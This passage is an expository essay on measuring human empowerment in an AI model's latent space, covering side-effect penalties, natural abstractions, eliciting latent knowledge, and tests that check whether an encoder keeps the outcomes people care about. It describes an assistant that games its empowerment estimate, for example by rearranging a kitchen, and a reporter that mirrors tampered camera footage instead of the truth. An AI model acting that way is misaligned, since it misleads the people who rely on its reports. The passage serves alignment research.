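A single number can't describe the layout of a large grid, so the penalty must have protected patterns that the latent space didn't represent in detail. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes many goals harder to achieve, including most randomly chosen ones. In line with this, an auxiliary reward made from a random projection of the image, with no trained encoder, cut side effects by 48% on the task with randomly appearing cells. It helped only slightly or not at all on the other three tasks.

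Larger latent spaces mostly did worse, even though they could keep more distinctions. Turner and colleagues found that auxiliary rewards based on more dimensions were harder to learn, which may explain the difference.

These results don't carry over easily to an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment. The penalty discourages any increase or decrease in the agent's own abilities. An agent that leaves a pattern alone preserves everything about it, including details the encoder missed. An assistant that tries to raise an estimate of a person's empowerment has to change things, and it can raise the estimate by giving up something the latent state omits for something it includes.

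### Whether good predictors share human concepts

Ordinary training might already give a model the concepts people use. This idea is known as the natural abstraction hypothesis, and Wentworth is its best-known advocate. It holds that a wide range of systems that learn to predict the same world will arrive at many of the same high-level concepts. *The Pointers Problem* gives a short version of the argument. Trees recur all over the Earth, and examining one teaches you something about the others. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice this pattern, because it is useful for prediction.

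If the hypothesis is right, G will often be computable from the latent state of a sufficiently good model. The Breakout models fit this, since the larger one usually kept the ball and a smaller one often lost it. But something can matter to a person without being useful for prediction. A particular photograph on a shelf, for example, never moves and predicts almost nothing, so a model can forecast the rest of the room very well without representing it.

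Even when the model has the right concept, someone has to find it in the latent state. The ceiling C_G ≤ E_Z holds if some function computes G from the latent state, even if nobody knows which function. But to give the dispenser more weight than the lamp, one has to know the function in order to tell which features of the latent state describe the dispenser. This is close to what Wentworth calls the pointers problem. People's values depend on variables in their own models of the world, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, and it is unclear what in the world or in an AI's model corresponds to those variables.

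Sometimes no latent space can keep the distinctions a person cares about. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. No function g sorts real outcomes into the classes this person cares about, and changing the encoder can't fix this.

Asking people to judge outcomes doesn't fully solve the problem either, because they can judge only what they notice. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. If a genocide is under way in one of these worlds but doesn't appear in the pictures, the person won't rank that world lower for it. The AI may then learn that the person objects to seeing mass graves in the news, rather than to genocide itself.

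In 2021 the Alignment Research Center described a related problem called eliciting latent knowledge. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people try to train a reporter that reads the AI's internal state and answers whether the diamond is still there. The reporter might learn to answer that question, or it might learn to predict what a person watching the camera footage would believe. These two reporters give the same answer on every example that people label correctly, but they disagree when someone has tampered with the camera, which is when the answer matters most. Similarly, if people labelled the training examples from video, a network that reads "medicine dispensed" from a latent state may have learned only whether the tablets looked right.

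### Learning the distinctions from people's comparisons

Some roboticists argue that people should supply the missing distinctions directly. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) define representation misalignment as a robot's learned representation failing to capture a person's, and recommend explicitly training the robot's to match. *What Matters to You?* (2023) defines alignment for camera images using comparisons among three videos, because nobody can observe a person's internal representation. A robot's encoder is well aligned if the videos it places close together are also the ones the person finds similar.

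Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, trained representations from such comparisons. They showed a person three robot movements and asked which two were most alike. If A and P are the similar pair, N is the third movement and d is the squared distance between two encodings, training minimises

max( d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0 ).

The loss is zero once N is further from A than P is by at least a margin α. Training adds a second term with A and P swapped. A movement that passes over a laptop should then end up far from one that avoids it, even if the arm's joints follow almost the same path in both.

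In the harder of two simulations, a robot arm moved around a table with a laptop and a person nearby. Each movement consisted of 2,037 numbers, which the encoder compressed to six. The simulated human judged similarity by four features: the height above the table, whether the arm held its load upright, and the distances to the laptop and to the person. Bobu and colleagues tested whether the encoding kept these features by freezing it, training a linear regression to predict the features from it, and measuring the error on new movements. With enough similarity comparisons, their encodings predicted the features better than those of an autoencoder trained to reconstruct the movements. But with only 100 comparisons, their method gave no clear advantage in learning people's preferences.

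Bobu and colleagues then asked ten people to answer 100 comparisons each, with two features instead of four. The resulting encoding was about twice as predictive of the true features as an untrained, random network's encoding. This shows that ordinary people's answers contain usable information, but a random network is a weak baseline, and the study didn't include an autoencoder for comparison. The researchers had also explained the two features to the participants beforehand, and they acknowledge that they had almost engineered the representation they were trying to recover.

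Nobody seems to have estimated empowerment in a latent space trained this way. Doing so would require comparisons between the results of people's own actions, such as three photographs of a kitchen after someone has used it. Such a space might also ease the weighting problem, if people's answers placed outcomes with important differences further apart. The effect would be weak because, in a Gaussian channel with fixed noise, doubling the distance between outcomes in one direction adds at most one bit.

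### How finely people choose to represent a task

If people keep only the distinctions they need, an encoder that keeps the same ones could be much simpler than one that reproduces the whole scene. Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, studied the choice of which distinctions to keep using a new quantity, representational empowerment. It is defined on a channel whose inputs are edits to an agent's own model of the world and whose outputs are the resulting models. It measures how many different models the agent can reliably reach, rather than the agent's influence over the world.

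Many different models may be equally useful, so Dai and colleagues then sort them by which goals the agent can achieve with each one. This is the same step as sorting outcomes with g, so by the data-processing inequality it can't increase empowerment. For example, ten edits that lead to ten different models give 3.32 bits before sorting, but zero after sorting if the agent can achieve the same goals with all ten.

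In one experiment, 70 people tried to work out the hidden rules connecting a set of flasks. Changing the temperature, colour or weight of one flask could affect others. At every step, participants chose what to change and whether to see the results on a scale of two, four or eight levels. More levels gave more detail but also more noise. Afterwards, they had to bring particular flasks to particular values.

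Participants chose the four-level scale 43% of the time, the eight-level scale 38% and the two-level scale 19%. Use of the four-level scale rose from 35% to 46% over the four tasks. People who used it more also achieved more goals, but the correlation was only 0.24. Dai and colleagues treat it as an association, not a causal effect. Representational empowerment predicted the choice of scale better than ordinary empowerment or expected information gain did.

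Dai and colleagues conclude that people build models to reach goals rather than to represent the world accurately. The experiment doesn't cleanly separate these aims. The finest scale was also the noisiest, so someone who wanted only an accurate picture of the rules could have had good reason to prefer the middle one. In the accompanying simulations, representational empowerment also helped agents recover the true causal rules, which is a measure of accuracy. The comparison with information gain is better evidence for their interpretation, but it covers only three scales, which the experimenters fixed in advance.

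The counting problem also appeared in the simulations. Agents that chose a scale by ordinary empowerment preferred the finest one in every condition, even when it was less reliable, because more levels produce more distinct states. On new tasks, agents that used ordinary empowerment to choose both the scale and what to change scored 0.12 for recovering the rules, where 1 is perfect. Agents that chose at random scored 0.37. Agents that used representational empowerment to choose the scale and ordinary empowerment to choose what to change scored 0.70. Ordinary empowerment was therefore useful for deciding how to act but worked poorly for deciding how much detail to keep.

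### Checking a particular latent space

One can test whether a particular latent space keeps what a particular person cares about, whatever one thinks of natural abstractions. The first step is to ask the person, and others who know them, which outcomes matter, before looking at what the model represents. The list should include things the person can't see, such as whether the tablets are genuine, and relations between objects. Relations are easy to leave out. When Dai and colleagues used a language model to propose goals for agents in small gridworlds, every goal concerned a single object or the agent's own state. In a later test, the agents had to place particular objects next to each other, and every method succeeded less than 15% of the time. Training could not reward learning the useful concept "next to" because no proposed goal required it.

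Next, one tests whether each outcome is decodable. As in the robot-arm experiment, one freezes the encoder, trains a small network to predict G from the latent state and measures its errors on new data. A linear regression is a strict test, since the information may be present in a form that only a nonlinear network can read. If the network is wrong with probability e and G has m classes, Fano's inequality limits the remaining uncertainty:

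H(G | Z′) ≤ h(e) + e log2(m − 1),

where h is the coin entropy defined earlier. With two classes and a 10% error rate, the limit is 0.47 bits. With eight classes and the same error rate, it is 0.75 bits. The earlier inequality then says that latent empowerment can fall short of the person's control over G by no more than this amount, assuming exact dynamics.

The choice of test data can easily make this result look too good. If tablets come out on 99 days in 100, a network that ignores the latent state and always answers "yes" will be right 99% of the time. The inequality requires the error rate under the actions that would give the person most control, so the test should include about as many days without tablets as with them. Someone may have to stage the rare cases, for instance by emptying the dispenser or taking the photograph off the shelf. The labels should come from opening the machine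 and inspecting the tablets, since labels from video can lead to the same mistake as the reporter in the vault.

Decoding shows only that the latent state describes the outcome, so a further test is needed to check whether the model predicts the person's effect on it. For example, the encoder may accurately represent tablets in a dispenser's tray while the transition model predicts that they appear at eight o'clock whatever anyone does. In a test with harmless dummy tablets, a volunteer can toss a coin to decide whether to press the dispenser's button. One then compares how much the press changes the real outcome with how much it changes the model's decoded prediction. If tablets appear after 90% of presses and never otherwise, but the model predicts the same chance either way, the person's modelled control over the dispenser is zero. Large samples aren't always necessary, since with 50 presses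 the margin of error on a 90% success rate is about 8 percentage points.

The assistant should be running during these trials, because its behaviour is part of the person's channel. The test also needs repeating after training, in the situations the trained assistant tends to create. A decoder that works in an ordinary kitchen may fail in one the assistant has rearranged to raise its estimate of the person's empowerment.

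A decoder that passes also lets a designer report control over each outcome separately, for example 3 bits for the lamp and 0.5 bits for the dispenser. Adding these up would bring back the weighting problem. The designer could instead set a minimum for the dispenser and let the assistant raise total empowerment only while control over the dispenser meets that minimum. Someone still has to say which outcomes matter most and should get a minimum, but that list is much shorter than a full account of the person's values.
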